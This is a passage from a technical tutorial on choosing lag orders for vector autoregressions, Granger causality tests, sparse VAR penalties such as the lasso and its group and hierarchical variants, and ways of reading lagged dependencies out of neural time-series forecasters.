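| Hannan-Quinn penalty | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| BIC penalty | 0.61 | 0.24 |

With 60 observations, BIC usually stops at one lag, AIC usually adds the second, and Hannan-Quinn could go either way. The drop varies by about 0.15 between samples of this length, so these choices aren't certain. BIC scores one and two lags about equally at around 118 observations. With 200, all three criteria will usually select the right order.

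Besides the false coefficient of about 0.28 on $x(t-1)$ described earlier, the VAR(1) raises the coefficient on $y(t-1)$ from 0.3 to about 0.42. Anyone who used this VAR as the reference for a lag-level graph would mark down a network that had correctly learned lag 2.

A look at the residuals could have caught it. If a model has enough lags, its residuals should not be correlated with earlier residuals. Brüggemann, Lütkepohl and Saikkonen (2003), in *Residual Autocorrelation Testing for Vector Error Correction Models*, describe this as a routine check, and study how the standard tests behave when some of the series are cointegrated. The usual joint test, for stationary series, adds up the residual correlations over the first $h$ lags:

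$$Q_h=n\sum_{j=1}^{h}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\hat C_j^{\top}\hat C_0^{-1}\hat C_j\hat C_0^{-1}\right)$$

where $\hat C_j$ is the covariance matrix between the residuals and the residuals $j$ steps earlier. If the order is sufficient, $Q_h$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $d^2(h-p)$ degrees of freedom.

In the example's VAR(1), the residual of $x$ has a correlation of about 0.40 with the residual of $y$ two steps later. The standard error at 60 observations is roughly 0.13, so the correlation should stand out in a plot, even in a sample where BIC selects one lag. The joint test is less sensitive because, with $h=4$, it combines 36 correlations, most of which are close to zero.

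### Too short or too long?

Gonzalo and Pitarakis note that many practitioners prefer AIC because too few lags lead to wrong inferences, while too many only make inferences less precise. Extra lags have true coefficients of zero, so including them makes the other estimates noisier, but those estimates still approach their true values as the record grows. Leaving out a lag that matters makes them approach wrong values, as with the 0.28 above.

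Most of the evidence on how lag choice affects results concerns impulse responses, which trace how a shock to one variable spreads through the system over time. Kilian (2001), in *Impulse Response Analysis in Vector Autoregressions with Unknown Lag Order*, found that the effects of including too few lags and too many are strongly asymmetric, and that models with too few can give misleadingly narrow confidence intervals. Choosing the number of lags by AIC doesn't always prevent this. *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (2024) reports 5,000 simulated samples of 240 observations, in which AIC selected a median of two lags. At all but very short horizons, the VAR's confidence intervals contained the true response much less often than they should have.

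Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Local Projections or VARs?*, advise macroeconomists to use VARs only with many lags, though they grant that VARs with few lags often have lower mean squared error. The best criterion for minimising that error depends on the data. Judging by mean squared error, Ivanov and Kilian (2001), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, favoured AIC for monthly series, Hannan-Quinn for quarterly series, and BIC for quarterly samples below 120 observations.

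A reference graph is more like the confidence intervals than the mean squared error, because people want to rely on its individual coefficients. That seems a good reason to err toward more lags when the record is long enough.

Some processes, such as the pair $x$ and $z$ from the previous section with $y$ unrecorded, need infinitely many lags, so no finite order is correct. *Information-Criterion-Based Lag Length Selection in Vector Autoregressive Approximations for I(2) Processes* (2023) explains that in such cases the selected order typically keeps growing with the sample size. The selected order then indicates how good an approximation the data can support.

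A long selected order can also result from shifts in the means of the series. Hellstern and Shojaie simulated three series with means that switched after every tenth of the record and a true order of two lags. At 5,000 observations, AIC, BIC and Hannan-Quinn never selected the right order, probably because a long stretch of past values helps identify which mean currently applies.

Their own criterion, MIC, did better here. It replaces the log determinant with the sum of the error variances. This sum falls as lags are added until the order is correct, then stays flat. In the three-variable process, it is 5.30 with no lags, 3.33 with one and 3.00 with two or more. MIC sets its penalty according to how much the sum, as estimated from the sample, still changes at orders above the maximum considered. On daily COVID-19 figures for New York City, MIC selected 8 lags where the other criteria selected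 24 to 30, and its forecast error was 1.04, compared with 1.30 or more for the others. It did worse than the others in simulations where the errors of different variables were correlated, because it ignores those correlations.

Forecast errors don't always separate the candidate orders so clearly. On the daily volatility of 16 stock series, Hellstern and Shojaie got orders of 2, 4, 7 and 9 from the four criteria, with forecast errors between 0.485 and 0.504. Networks that had learned to use such different numbers of lags could therefore forecast about equally well.

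### What the order does to a Granger verdict

Too few lags can hide a link completely. If $x$ in the example did not depend on its own past, $x(t-1)$ would carry no information about $x(t-2)$, and a VAR(1) would show no link from $x$ to $y$.

Using too few lags can also create a false link. Let $y(t)=0.6\,y(t-2)+\text{noise}$ and $z(t)=y(t-1)+\text{noise}$, with independent noises of variance 1, so $z$ has no effect on $y$. A VAR(1) leaves out $y(t-2)$, and $z(t-1)$ is a noisy copy of it. Omitted-variable bias therefore gives $z(t-1)$ a coefficient of about 0.37, and with a few hundred observations the test will reject the null hypothesis of no Granger causality almost every time. Adding the second lag brings the population coefficient back to zero.

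VAR studies in the 1980s suggested that monetary shocks hardly mattered for output. *Money and the business cycle* (1988) disputed this, attributing the result to omitted variables and wrong lag lengths after comparing models with four and eight lags. It found that money growth Granger-causes output growth, with money shocks accounting for 22% of the forecast error variance.

Using too many lags reduces the test's power. In the earlier F test, with 200 observations and two lags, a drop in the sum of squared residuals from 230 to 200 gave $F\approx14.5$. If the same drop had come from regressions with twelve lags of each variable, the full regression would have 37 coefficients, and $F$ would be $(30/12)/(200/163)\approx2.0$, with a p-value of about 0.02. The link would pass a single test at the 5% level, but its p-value would be far above the Bonferroni threshold for ninety tests.

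### Searching for a significant lag

Because the test's result can change with the number of lags, trying several lag lengths makes a false positive more likely. If a researcher tests two unrelated series with one lag and then with two, each time at the 5% level, the chance that at least one test rejects is about 7.5% in a long record. The chance rises with each additional lag length tried.

In *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, Bruns and Stern (2019) simulated the whole process of Granger testing, including p-hacking, which means selecting results because they are significant. They also found that false Granger links can arise without any intent to p-hack. When the VAR has a small or moderate number of degrees of freedom, information criteria tend to select too many lags, and the overfitted models tend to produce false links. This happens because when noise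 makes useless lags fit a sample well, the criterion adds them, and a test of their coefficients is also likely to reject the null hypothesis. The advice to err on the side of more lags therefore does not apply to short time series.

The R package *grangersearch* (2026) has a function that runs the test at several lag orders, one to four by default, and plots the p-values. This helps check robustness, because a link that appears at only one order is somewhat suspect. Choosing the order with the smallest p-value and then reporting that p-value would be p-hacking.

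### Lag selection made for Granger tests

A VAR gives every variable the same number of lags in every equation, which wastes coefficients if some links are slow and others fast. *Autoregressive modelling and money-income causality detection* (Hsiao, 1981) lets each variable have its own number of lags. The analyst first predicts $y$ from its own past alone and picks the number of lags with the lowest final prediction error. The analyst then keeps that number fixed and adds lags of $x$ one at a time, again choosing the number with the lowest error. If the best model with $x$ has a lower error than the best model without it, $x$ Granger-causes $y$.

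For target $y$ in the three-variable process, this procedure could select one lag of $y$, two of $x$ and none of $z$, which makes three lag coefficients instead of the VAR(2)'s six. The test is lenient, though, because FPE behaves like AIC, so even with a single candidate lag it would include an unrelated $x$ about 16% of the time.

Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, object that the standard criteria select for overall fit, while a Granger test checks whether $x$ helps predict $y$. They propose two methods for pairs of series. Granger minimum p-value (GMP) runs the Granger test at every lag order and keeps the order with the smallest p-value. The Granger likelihood-ratio method (GLR) always includes the maximum number of lags of $y$. It starts with the same number of lags of $x$ and removes them one at a time, oldest first,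 until a removal makes the fit significantly worse at the 1% level.

One simulation compared methods for choosing the number of lags, using 24 source series and 18 targets with 1,000 time steps each. Each target was the sum of four sources, shifted by a random delay of 7 to 21 steps, plus noise, which gave 72 linked pairs and 360 unlinked ones. It was repeated 100 times at three noise levels. At the middle level, the average error in the delay for linked pairs was 12.5 steps for BIC, 11.7 for Hannan-Quinn, 4.2 for AIC, 1.0 for GMP and 0.4 for GLR. For the ordinary sequential tests, it was 0.5 or slightly less.

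To capture a delay of 14, a model needs 14 lags of both series, or 28 coefficients. BIC adds a penalty of $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ for each coefficient, whereas AIC adds 2. Most of these coefficients improve the fit too little to offset BIC's penalty, so BIC selects fewer than 14 lags, which explains its poor result.

GLR was less reliable at detecting whether a link exists. It reported a lag for about 19% of the unlinked pairs, the rate expected from up to 21 tests at the 1% level, since $1-0.99^{21}\approx0.19$. Because unlinked pairs were five times as common as linked ones, about half of the links it reported were false. GMP can't be judged on this because it always returns a lag. Sylvester and colleagues call it a heuristic without a predictable way to control false positives, and its smallest p-value is the kind that Bruns and Stern warn about.

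Both methods therefore look better suited to estimating the delay of a link that there is already reason to believe in. To test for the link as well, one could choose the lag on one part of the record and run the test on another.

### Lag order, relevant lags and context length

In those simulations each linked pair has a single delay, so finding the order is the same task as finding the lag that matters. Usually the two tasks differ. For example, the three-variable process has order 2, but the link from $x$ to $y$ is its only dependence at lag 2. Order selection can only drop whole lags, starting with the longest. Dropping lags from the middle, or single coefficients, requires a sparse VAR.

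A selected order of 2 is therefore weak evidence against a link at lag 7. Extending the three-variable VAR to lag 7 also brings in lags 3 to 6, which adds 45 coefficients in total. With 200 observations, these coefficients raise the BIC penalty by about 1.19, and fitting noise offsets only about 0.23 of that. A single real link at lag 7 would have to reduce its target's error variance by around 60% for BIC to favor including it. If a network's attributions point to $x(t-7)$, a better check is to add that one term to the target's equation and test it on data not used to train the network. At the same sample size, a reduction of about 2% would then be significant at the 5% level.

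A network's context length determines which lags it receives but doesn't show which ones it uses. Whoever builds the network chooses the context length, often for reasons of memory or convenience. With a context length of 96, the network receives 288 past values of the three series, but a good one-step forecast of $y$ needs only two of them, $x(t-2)$ and $y(t-1)$.

When the context is shorter than the true order, the network has the same problem as a VAR with too few lags. If it sees only the latest time step of the three-variable process, its best prediction of $y(t)$ uses $x(t-1)$ as a stand-in for $x(t-2)$, with a weight of about 0.28. An attribution that shows this weight describes the network correctly. It would also agree closely with the VAR(1) that BIC tends to select from 60 observations, even though the process has no link from $x$ to $y$ at lag 1.

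## How do sparse autoregressions pick out variables and lags?

Even with few lags, a vector autoregression can have too many coefficients to estimate well. Ten variables and five lags give 500 lag coefficients, so each equation has 50 plus a constant. If the predictors are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error of least squares on new data would be about seven times the noise variance with 60 observations and about 1.34 times with 200. With fewer than 51 observations, least squares has no unique solution.

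The problem occurs in real data. In *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2014) fitted VARs to 40 standardized quarterly series for the US economy. AIC selected three lags, or 120 lag coefficients per equation, and the mean squared forecast error was 3.78. Always predicting each series' average gave an error of 0.65. BIC selected no lags, so its error was also 0.65.

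A sparse VAR assumes that most of the coefficients are zero, or close to it, and lets the data decide which ones.

### The lasso

The most common method is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced for ordinary regression in 1996. Write $a_{ij,k}$ for the coefficient on variable $j$ at lag $k$ in the equation for variable $i$. With the series centred so that no constant is needed, the lasso chooses the coefficients for target $i$ that minimize

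$$\frac1n\sum_t\Big(v_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{p}a_{ij,k}\,v_j(t-k)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{p}|a_{ij,k}|$$

The first term is the usual squared error. The second is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Analysts usually rescale the series to equal variance first, since otherwise the penalty depends on the units.

The lasso sets some coefficients exactly to zero because its absolute-value penalty rises at a constant rate, even near zero. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and least squares would give a coefficient $b$. Moving that coefficient away from zero at first reduces the squared error at a rate of $2|b|$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. If $2|b|$ is below $\lambda$, any move increases the sum of error and penalty, so the coefficient stays at zero. Otherwise the lasso shrinks $b$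 toward zero by $\lambda/2$. Ridge regression penalizes the square of the coefficient, which is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks coefficients without eliminating them.

In the three-variable process, with two lags, unlimited data, the original units and $\lambda=0.2$, the lasso recovers the correct graph, keeping the five true links and setting the other thirteen of the eighteen coefficients to zero. It underestimates all five links, giving 0.425, 0.54, 0.26, 0.66 and 0.17, where the true values are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2.

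### Group and hierarchical penalties

The lasso treats $x(t-1)$ and $x(t-2)$ as unrelated predictors. The group lasso puts all the lags of one variable into a group and replaces the sum of absolute values with

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sqrt{a_{ij,1}^2+\dots+a_{ij,p}^2}$$

The group penalty has the same kind of corner at zero, but it applies to all of a variable's lag coefficients together. The variable therefore enters at every lag or at none, which suits a graph that shows links between variables without separating them by lag.

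Nicholson and colleagues wanted a penalty that drops long lags first. Their most flexible version, the elementwise one, is

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\sqrt{a_{ij,k}^2+\dots+a_{ij,p}^2}$$

The groups are nested, with the longest lag in all of them and lag 1 in only one. A coefficient can therefore be nonzero only if the same variable's coefficients at shorter lags are nonzero too.

Suppose least squares gives $x$ the coefficients 0.05, 0.6 and 0.08 at lags 1, 2 and 3, the predictors are uncorrelated, and the threshold is 0.2. The lasso returns 0, 0.4 and 0. The group lasso multiplies all three coefficients by the same factor and returns 0.03, 0.40 and 0.05. The hierarchical penalty starts at the longest lag. It removes lag 3, shrinks lag 2 to 0.4, and then shrinks lags 1 and 2 by a common factor, returning 0.03, 0.20 and 0.

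There are two more rigid versions. The componentwise penalty gives each equation a single longest lag for all variables. The own-other penalty does nearly the same, but lets a target's own past reach one lag further back than the others. Here is the smallest set of coefficients that each penalty can keep in the three-variable process without losing a true link, if the analyst allows five lags:

| Penalty | Equation for $x$ | Equation for $y$ | Equation for $z$ | Total |
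|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | $x$ at 1 | $x$ at 2, $y$ at 1 | $y$, $z$ at 1 | 5 |
| Group lasso | $x$ at 1–5 | $x$, $y$ at 1–5 | $y$, $z$ at 1–5 | 25 |
| Componentwise | all at 1 | all at 1–2 | all at 1 | 12 |
| Own-other | $x$ at 1 | all at 1–2 | all at 1 | 10 |
| Elementwise | $x$ at 1 | $x$ at 1–2, $y$ at 1 | $y$, $z$ at 1 | 6 |

Only the lasso can produce the exact lag-level graph. The elementwise penalty comes close, but it is built on the assumption that recent lags matter more, which is wrong for delayed effects. It must therefore include the false link from $x(t-1)$ to $y(t)$, however much data there is. If its graph were used as the reference, a network that correctly ignores $x(t-1)$ would be marked down.

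The componentwise penalty estimated lags most accurately in a simulation that matched its assumption. Nicholson and colleagues simulated ten series, of which four depended on all ten up to lag 2, three depended on all ten up to lag 5, and three depended on none. They allowed 12 lags and added up the errors in the longest lag for each pair. As a fraction of the error from reporting no lags at all, the total was 0.57 for the componentwise penalty, 0.78 for BIC, 0.86 for the elementwise penalty, 0.99 for the lasso and 2.64 for AIC. This measure penalizes the lasso heavily, because a single stray coefficient at lag 12 counts as an error of up to 12. But Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2019), in *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs*, also warn that the ordinary lasso occasionally selects spurious high lags.

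On the 40 economic series, the choice of penalty hardly affected the forecasts. The one-step errors were 0.494 for own-other, 0.501 for elementwise and 0.510 for the lasso. The elementwise model's equation for GDP growth left out past GDP growth and instead used several components of GDP, such as exports and imports. Nicholson and colleagues caution that a zero means only that the variable isn't needed given the others in the model. Forcing some of those others to zero could bring different variables in. A network that relied on past GDP growth might therefore forecast just as well without having learned anything false.

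### What the theory guarantees

The best-known guarantee comes from Basu and Michailidis (2015), in *Regularized estimation in sparse high-dimensional time series models*. For any stable Gaussian VAR with $s$ nonzero coefficients, $d$ variables, $p$ lags and enough observations, a suitable penalty keeps the total squared error of the lasso coefficients, with high probability, below a constant times

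$$s\,\frac{2\ln d+\ln p}{n}$$

This expression depends on the number of candidate coefficients only through its logarithm. Going from 10 to 100 variables with five lags raises the number of coefficients from 500 to 50,000, but if the number of true links stays the same, the expression grows by a factor of only 1.74. The constant depends on the process and gets worse as the process approaches instability or the noises become more strongly correlated. *A Survey of Estimation Methods for Sparse High-dimensional Time Series Models* (2021) lists similar bounds for non-Gaussian processes, including some with heavy-tailed noise.

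The bound also holds if $p$ is larger than the true lag order, so in theory setting the maximum too high does little harm. But when Nicholson and colleagues raised the maximum to as many as 50 lags in the simulation with ten series, the lasso's forecasts got substantially worse, while those of the hierarchical penalties stayed about the same.

Estimates with a small total error can still give the wrong graph, because the error can be spread over many small false coefficients. Basu and Michailidis set every estimate smaller than $\lambda$ to zero and bound the number of false coefficients that remain at $192s/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant of the process. In the three-variable process $\alpha$ is at most ½, so the bound allows at least 1,920 false links in a VAR(2) that has eighteen coefficients. The bound is useful for judging how the number of false links scales in very large systems,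 but it is uninformative for a small one. Avoiding missed links also requires assuming that no true coefficient is too close to zero.

Selecting exactly the right set of variables and lags requires a condition on the correlations between predictors, which Peng Zhao and Bin Yu named the irrepresentable condition in 2006. It involves regressing each predictor that doesn't belong in the equation on those that do. When each resulting coefficient is multiplied by the sign (+1 or −1) of the matching true link, the products must add up to a number between −1 and 1.

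The three-variable process meets the condition, but not by a wide margin. The hardest case is $y(t-2)$ in the equation for $z$. Because $y(t-2)$ influenced both $y(t-1)$ and $z(t-1)$, regressing $y(t-2)$ on those two gives coefficients of 0.25 and 0.57, which sum to about 0.83.

The condition is easy to break. Suppose a target responds positively to yesterday's values of two independent stocks, each with variance 1, and the data also include an index equal to their sum plus noise with variance 0.25. After rescaling to variance 1, the index has a coefficient of ⅔ on each stock, for a sum of 1.33. No positive penalty then selects the right set, even with unlimited data, because the index can represent both stocks with a smaller penalty than two separate coefficients.

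Correlated noise can also make it harder for the lasso to pick out true links. Basu and Michailidis used AUROC to measure how well the lasso ranked true links above absent ones. AUROC is the probability that a random true link gets a higher score than a random absent one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one design, with 30 series and 120 time points, raising the noise correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.63. A version of the lasso that estimates and adjusts for the noise correlations stayed at 0.85.

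### Why neighbouring lags trade places

As $\lambda$ falls from a high value, the first coefficient to become nonzero is that of the predictor most strongly correlated with the target in the sample. If two lags of a slowly changing series are nearly identical, noise can easily give the wrong lag the stronger correlation.

Let $r$ be the correlation between $x(t-1)$ and $x(t-2)$, and suppose that only $x(t-2)$ affects the target. With both predictors rescaled to variance 1, a true coefficient of $\beta$ and noise of variance 1, the chance that $x(t-1)$ comes in first is

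$$\Phi\!\left(-\beta\sqrt{\frac{n(1-r)}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The link from $x$ to $y$ in the example has $r=0.5$ and, after rescaling, $\beta\approx0.69$. Leaving aside the past of $y$, the chance of a swap with 60 observations is about 0.4%. If $r$ were 0.95, as it might be for hourly temperatures, the chance would be about 20%.

Lowering the penalty brings in the right lag, but the wrong one may well remain in the model. Suppose $x(t-1)$ and $x(t-3)$ each affect the target with a coefficient of 0.3, $x(t-2)$ has no effect, and $x$ has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9. The irrepresentable condition then holds, but with a sum of 0.994, just under the limit of 1, so reliably excluding $x(t-2)$ would take tens of thousands of observations.

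The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso, which makes it more likely to select correlated predictors together. Hecq and colleagues got much the same results with it as with the lasso in their Granger tests. When checking a network on slow series, it seems fairer to accept a lag within a step or two of the reference than to demand an exact match.

### Why a penalty tuned for forecasting keeps false links

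Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by trying many values and keeping the one with the lowest forecast error on held-out data. This tends to give a penalty that is too small for finding the right links, as Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge about their own procedure.

A lasso penalty chosen for forecasting tends to keep useless predictors because $\lambda$ controls both selection and shrinkage. A large $\lambda$ removes useless predictors, but it also shrinks the real coefficients, which makes the forecasts worse. Suppose an equation has 50 uncorrelated candidates, of which two matter and have coefficients well above the noise. The penalty with the lowest expected forecast error has a threshold of about 1.48 standard errors, at which the lasso keeps nearly seven of the 48 useless predictors on average. More data doesn't reduce that number, because the best threshold shrinks in proportion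 to the standard errors.

Reducing the expected number of false links to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 3.1 standard errors. With 200 observations, that threshold raises the excess forecast error from about 4% of the noise variance to about 10%. The higher threshold is a poor choice for forecasting but probably the better one for building a reference graph.

To recover lags, Nicholson and colleagues refitted the selected coefficients with a ridge penalty before measuring the forecast error, which undoes much of the shrinkage. They also chose the largest $\lambda$ whose error was within one standard error of the lowest. Another way to choose $\lambda$ is by BIC, using the number of nonzero coefficients as the number of parameters.

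### From selection to a valid test

The threshold that a lasso coefficient must pass to be nonzero doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of false positives. As with tests after lag selection, ordinary p-values from a least-squares refit tend to be too small, because noise influenced which predictors were selected. In the calculation with 50 candidates, 36% of the useless predictors that pass the first threshold would also pass an ordinary test at the 5% level.

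Selection can also remove a variable that the test requires. To test whether $x$ Granger-causes $z$, the regression has to include $y$. If the effect of $y$ on $z$ were weak, the lasso could drop $y$, and the indirect effect of $x$ through $y$ would then appear as a direct effect, as it does in the bivariate test.

Hecq and colleagues deal with this by selecting the control variables more than once, a method called post-double-selection. One lasso predicts the target from the past of every series except $x$. Then, for each lag of $x$, another lasso predicts that lag from the same predictors. The analyst keeps every predictor that any of these lassos selects, adds all the lags of $x$, and tests the lags of $x$ jointly by least squares. Omitting a control biases the test only if it both helps predict the target and correlates with the lags of $x$. Such a control is omitted only if the lasso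 for the target and the lassos for the lags all fail to select it.

The simulations covered systems of 10 to 100 series with 50 to 500 observations, with 1,000 runs of each. With the penalty chosen by BIC, tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis in roughly 4% to 7% of cases, including in systems that were not sparse. Bivariate tests did so in up to 45% of cases. A stricter criterion, which keeps fewer controls, gave false-positive rates of up to about 12% in one design. A heavy penalty can therefore make this test worse, even though it gives a cleaner graph when the selected set is read directly. The test was also weaker with less data, detecting a coefficient of 0.2 in only 50% to 60% of cases with 100 observations, compared with more than 80% with 200.

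Hecq and colleagues then tested whether the daily volatility of each of 30 US stocks helps predict that of each other stock, using 2,236 trading days and a 1% significance level. Among the 870 ordered pairs, they found 803 links with bivariate tests and 54 with post-double-selection. This record is long enough to fit an ordinary VAR with all 30 stocks, which gave 44 links, 43 of which post-double-selection also found. On a record of only 284 days, the ordinary VAR gave 5 links and post-double-selection gave 91.

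Even the 54 links depend on what else is in the regression. Adding the 435 correlations between the stocks as controls raised the number of links to 113, and only 31 of the original 54 were among them. The 870 tests, run at the 1% level without correcting for multiple testing, would produce about nine false links if there were no real links, which is too few to explain the change.

Debiasing takes a different route, and corrects the lasso estimates themselves. For predictor $w_j$, a second lasso predicts $w_j$ from all the other predictors and leaves a residual $r_j$. The corrected coefficient is

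$$\tilde a_j=\hat a_j+\frac{\sum_t r_j(t)\,\hat\varepsilon(t)}{\sum_t r_j(t)\,w_j(t)}$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the lasso estimate and $\hat\varepsilon$ the residual of the original lasso. The added term restores what the penalty took away. If $r_j$ were exactly uncorrelated with the other predictors, the result would be the least-squares coefficient. The corrected estimates are approximately normal, so they come with confidence intervals and p-values, though none of them is exactly zero any more.

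This requires more sparsity than the error bounds do. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) states that, for ordinary regression, the number of nonzero coefficients must be small compared with $\sqrt n/\ln m$, where $m$ is the number of candidates. With 200 observations and 50 candidates, this ratio is 3.6. The condition concerns large samples and sets no exact limit, but a ratio that low suggests caution even in an equation with two or three real links.

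Researchers have extended debiasing to time series. Hecq and colleagues cite Krampe and colleagues (2018), who combined it with a bootstrap for sparse VARs, and Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), who used it for Granger tests that control the share of false links. *Inference for High-Dimensional Local Projection* (2026) proves approximate normality for regressions that predict several steps ahead directly, and would be a natural reference for a network that does the same. *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2026) proves that any fixed number of debiased coefficients are jointly normal in large samples, under its assumptions about the predictors. *Joint modeling and inference of multiple-subject high-dimensional sparse vector autoregressive models* (2025) covers several subjects, each with their own recording.

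### Stability selection

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed a simpler safeguard, stability selection, in 2010. It runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the predictors that the lasso selects in a large share of the runs, such as 80%. For a VAR, one can first put each target value in a row with its own lags and then sample whole rows, so that each value stays matched with its lags.

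If each run selects $q$ of $m$ candidates on average and the required share is $\pi$, the expected number of false selections is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,m}$$

With 50 candidates, five selections per run and a required share of 80%, the formula gives 0.83 false links per equation, or about eight in a system of ten. With three selections per run, it gives 0.3 per equation. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that all useless predictors are equally likely to be selected. Lagged time series violate both assumptions, so the formula is a rough guide here.

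A link can disappear from the graph when the lasso alternates between neighbouring lags. If it selects $x(t-1)$ in 45% of the runs and $x(t-2)$ in the other 55%, neither lag reaches the 80% cutoff, even though every run selects some lag of $x$. Counting the runs that select any lag of $x$ recovers the variable-level link but does not determine its lag.

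## How is dependency structure read out of a neural forecaster?

In a VAR, the dependence of $y(t)$ on $x(t-2)$ is a single coefficient. A neural forecaster spreads it over many weights, most of which also serve other inputs and targets, so a readout has to summarize the dependence in one score. Some methods build the network so that its weights are easy to interpret. Others take an ordinary network and compute the score from its weights, attention, derivatives or forecast errors.

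### Networks built to be read

Most networks predict all variables jointly through shared hidden units, which makes their input weights hard to interpret. In the three-variable process, $x$ affects $y$ but not $z$. Setting all the weights that lead out of $x$ to zero would remove it from both forecasts. Tank, Covert and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality*, therefore trained a separate network for each target. The first layer of each network computes

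$$\mathbf h(t)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{p}W_k\,\mathbf v(t-k)+\mathbf b\Big)$$

where $\mathbf h(t)$ holds the hidden units and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Write $\mathbf w_{j,k}$ for column $j$ of $W_k$. It holds every weight through which variable $j$ at lag $k$ enters the network, so if the column is zero, the forecast cannot depend on that input.

Tank and colleagues add one of three penalties for each variable $j$, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the squared error:

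$$\begin{aligned}
\text{group:}\quad&\|(\mathbf w_{j,1},\dots,\mathbf w_{j,p})\|\\
\text{mixed:}\quad&\alpha\,\|(\mathbf w_{j,1},\dots,\mathbf w_{j,p})\|+(1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^p\|\mathbf w_{j,k}\|\\
\text{hierarchical:}\quad&\sum_{k=1}^p\|(\mathbf w_{j,k},\dots,\mathbf w_{j,p})\|
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The group and hierarchical penalties are the same as in the sparse VAR, except that a column of weights replaces each coefficient. The hierarchical penalty selects a longest lag for each pair of variables, so again it can't keep $x(t-2)$ in the equation for $y$ without $x(t-1)$, although the mixed penalty can.

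Ordinary gradient training would leave the unwanted weights small but not zero, so Tank and colleagues follow each gradient step with a shrinking step. For the group penalty, this step multiplies all the weights of variable $j$, collected in $\mathbf w_j$, by $\max(0,\,1-\lambda\gamma/\|\mathbf w_j\|)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. Groups with norm at most $\lambda\gamma$ become exactly zero. Tank and colleagues also built a version with a recurrent network, which processes the series one step at a time and carries a summary forward. It uses the same input weights at every step, so those weights can show which variables matter but not at which lags.

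If an input's column of first-layer weights is all zeros, the forecast doesn't depend on that input. The forecast can also be independent of an input with a nonzero column, because later layers can cancel its effect. Tank and colleagues rely on the penalty to set such an input's column to zero instead.

The size of a nonzero column is even harder to interpret. In *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks*, Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022) noticed that a penalty on only some of the weights can be avoided. If the hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, then halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights halves the penalty without changing any forecast. Repeating this brings the penalty close to zero without removing any link. They therefore normalize the weights during training. Without normalization, a column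 could be large only because the next layer's weights are small. *Generating Hypotheses of Dynamic Causal Graphs in Neuroscience* (2025) still treats first-layer magnitudes as the strengths of lagged Granger links.

Horváth and colleagues also proposed giving each variable and each lag its own factor and multiplying every input by the factors for its variable and its lag. This works for recurrent networks too, and needs only $d+p$ factors per target instead of $d\times p$. But these factors can't describe the equation for $y$ in the example. Keeping $x$ at lag 2 and $y$ at lag 1 requires nonzero factors for both variables and both lags, which also lets in $x$ at lag 1 and $y$ at lag 2.

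Another design, generalized vector autoregression (GVAR), keeps the form of a VAR but lets networks produce the coefficients:

$$\hat{\mathbf v}(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\Psi_k\big(\mathbf v(t-k)\big)\,\mathbf v(t-k)$$

In GVAR, each $\Psi_k$ is a network that outputs a $d\times d$ matrix of coefficients. The coefficients have signs and can change over time, and training penalizes both their size and abrupt changes in them. To get a variable-level graph, GVAR takes the median absolute coefficient over time at each lag and uses the largest of these medians as the score for each pair of variables. The scores are rarely exactly zero, so GVAR sets a cutoff by repeating the analysis on the series in reverse order and comparing the results (Suryadi, Ong and Chew, 2022, *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*).

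GVAR can represent the earlier example $y(t)=x(t-1)^2+\text{noise}$, which a VAR misses, by making the coefficient on $x(t-1)$ equal to $x(t-1)$. The same flexibility can hide a link. If the best forecast is the product $x(t-1)\,z(t-1)$, the network can use $z(t-1)$ as the coefficient on $x(t-1)$ and set the coefficient on $z(t-1)$ to zero. This gives the best forecast, but the table of coefficients shows no link from $z$.

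### The weights of an ordinary forecaster

A joint network with one hidden layer has the form

$$\hat{\mathbf v}(t)=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf u+\mathbf b_{\text{in}})+\mathbf b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\mathbf u$ stacks all the past values in the context. The product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ has one row per target and one column per past value, as a VAR's coefficients do. Each entry multiplies the weight into a hidden unit by the weight out of it and adds up the results over all the hidden units. A simple readout takes the absolute values, $|W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}|$. The rescaling that Horváth and colleagues describe does not affect it, because the two changes cancel in the product.

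If $\sigma$ were linear, the product would equal the network's VAR coefficients. With ReLUs, the product includes every unit as if it were active in every window. If each unit is active in half the windows, the average derivative of the forecast is half the product, so the ranking is still right. But a unit that is never active still contributes fully to the product, even though it has no effect on the forecast.

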